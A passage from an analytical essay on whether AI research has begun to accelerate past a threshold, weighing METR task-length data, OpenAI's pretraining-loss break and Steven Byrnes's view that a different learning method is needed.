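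Benchmarks can make agents look more independent than they are. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete inside companies with estimates based on benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

### One jump or a continuing acceleration?

Anthropic's doubling could have another cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's similar change came in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once because of the same kind of training. Coding agents can't explain OpenAI's speed-up because they were not yet good enough in 2024. If this is right, METR has mostly measured a late benefit of reinforcement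 learning.

Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable class of model, in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data on the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace. The unreleased models in METR's data make that harder to believe. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. We would expect a jump followed by faster progress from a threshold, but also from a larger model that arrives while AI is helping more with research.

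OpenAI's pretraining figures show a sharper break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the prediction penalty of its base models on a fixed sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The penalty fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

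overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-4's penalty was about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. That improvement would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but would take one year at the new rate. The curve did not show what the model would be able to do, however. As Yudkowsky put it, "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)).

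The break may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the penalty should soon fall more slowly again. If AI is driving the research instead, the penalty should keep falling quickly, or faster still.

The prediction penalty also leaves out much of a model's capability. Mowshowitz notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although reasoning training made the later model far more capable. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that openly released reasoning models with equally good base models still improve about half as fast as the best open models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader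 measures of capability do not show the 2026 break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

Speed can double once even if *k* is below 1, so researchers need repeated measurements to tell whether AI has crossed a threshold.

| What to measure | Sign of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Time between equal gains in capability, after allowing for growth in computing | Each gain takes less time than the one before |
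| Research by similar teams using older and newer models | Each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did |
| Success at choosing research questions, as well as at coding | Judgement stops holding back the rest of the work |
| A model with months of experience against a fresh copy that has its notes | The experienced model keeps pulling ahead, including at other jobs |

Companies would have to include unreleased models in the first two, because AI may speed up their research months before the public sees the result.

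### A threshold outside language models

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks crossing the important threshold will require a different kind of AI from LLMs. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same basic brain, although evolution had not prepared them for any of these. Byrnes concludes that the brain uses a fairly simple and very general method of learning, which LLMs lack. In his view, developers make up for this with enormous computing power and special training for each skill. He expects a system with the right method to need less than a thousandth of the computing power used to train LLMs in 2022, perhaps only one gaming graphics card.

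The human brain shows that a better way of learning is possible, since a child needs far less text than an LLM. But people invented rockets using thousands of years of culture as well as their brains. The Nicaraguan homesigners had ordinary human brains, yet without a language they could not reliably count sets larger than three. An AI with a simple method of learning might therefore need a great deal of human knowledge before it could do advanced science, though it could read that knowledge quickly.

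Byrnes argued that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it, since the Riemann hypothesis had also gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize. Claude has since helped to prove it. The example still shows that a valuable discovery can take a very long time, but the proof weakens another of his predictions, that LLMs would be no more than a useful tool in the search for a better kind of AI. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might also help find the method he has in mind.

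If Byrnes is right, tracking LLM progress would give little warning. Researchers would also have to watch for small systems that learn many unfamiliar tasks from little data. The small networks that solve ARC puzzles take little compute to train, but so far each can do only grid puzzles.
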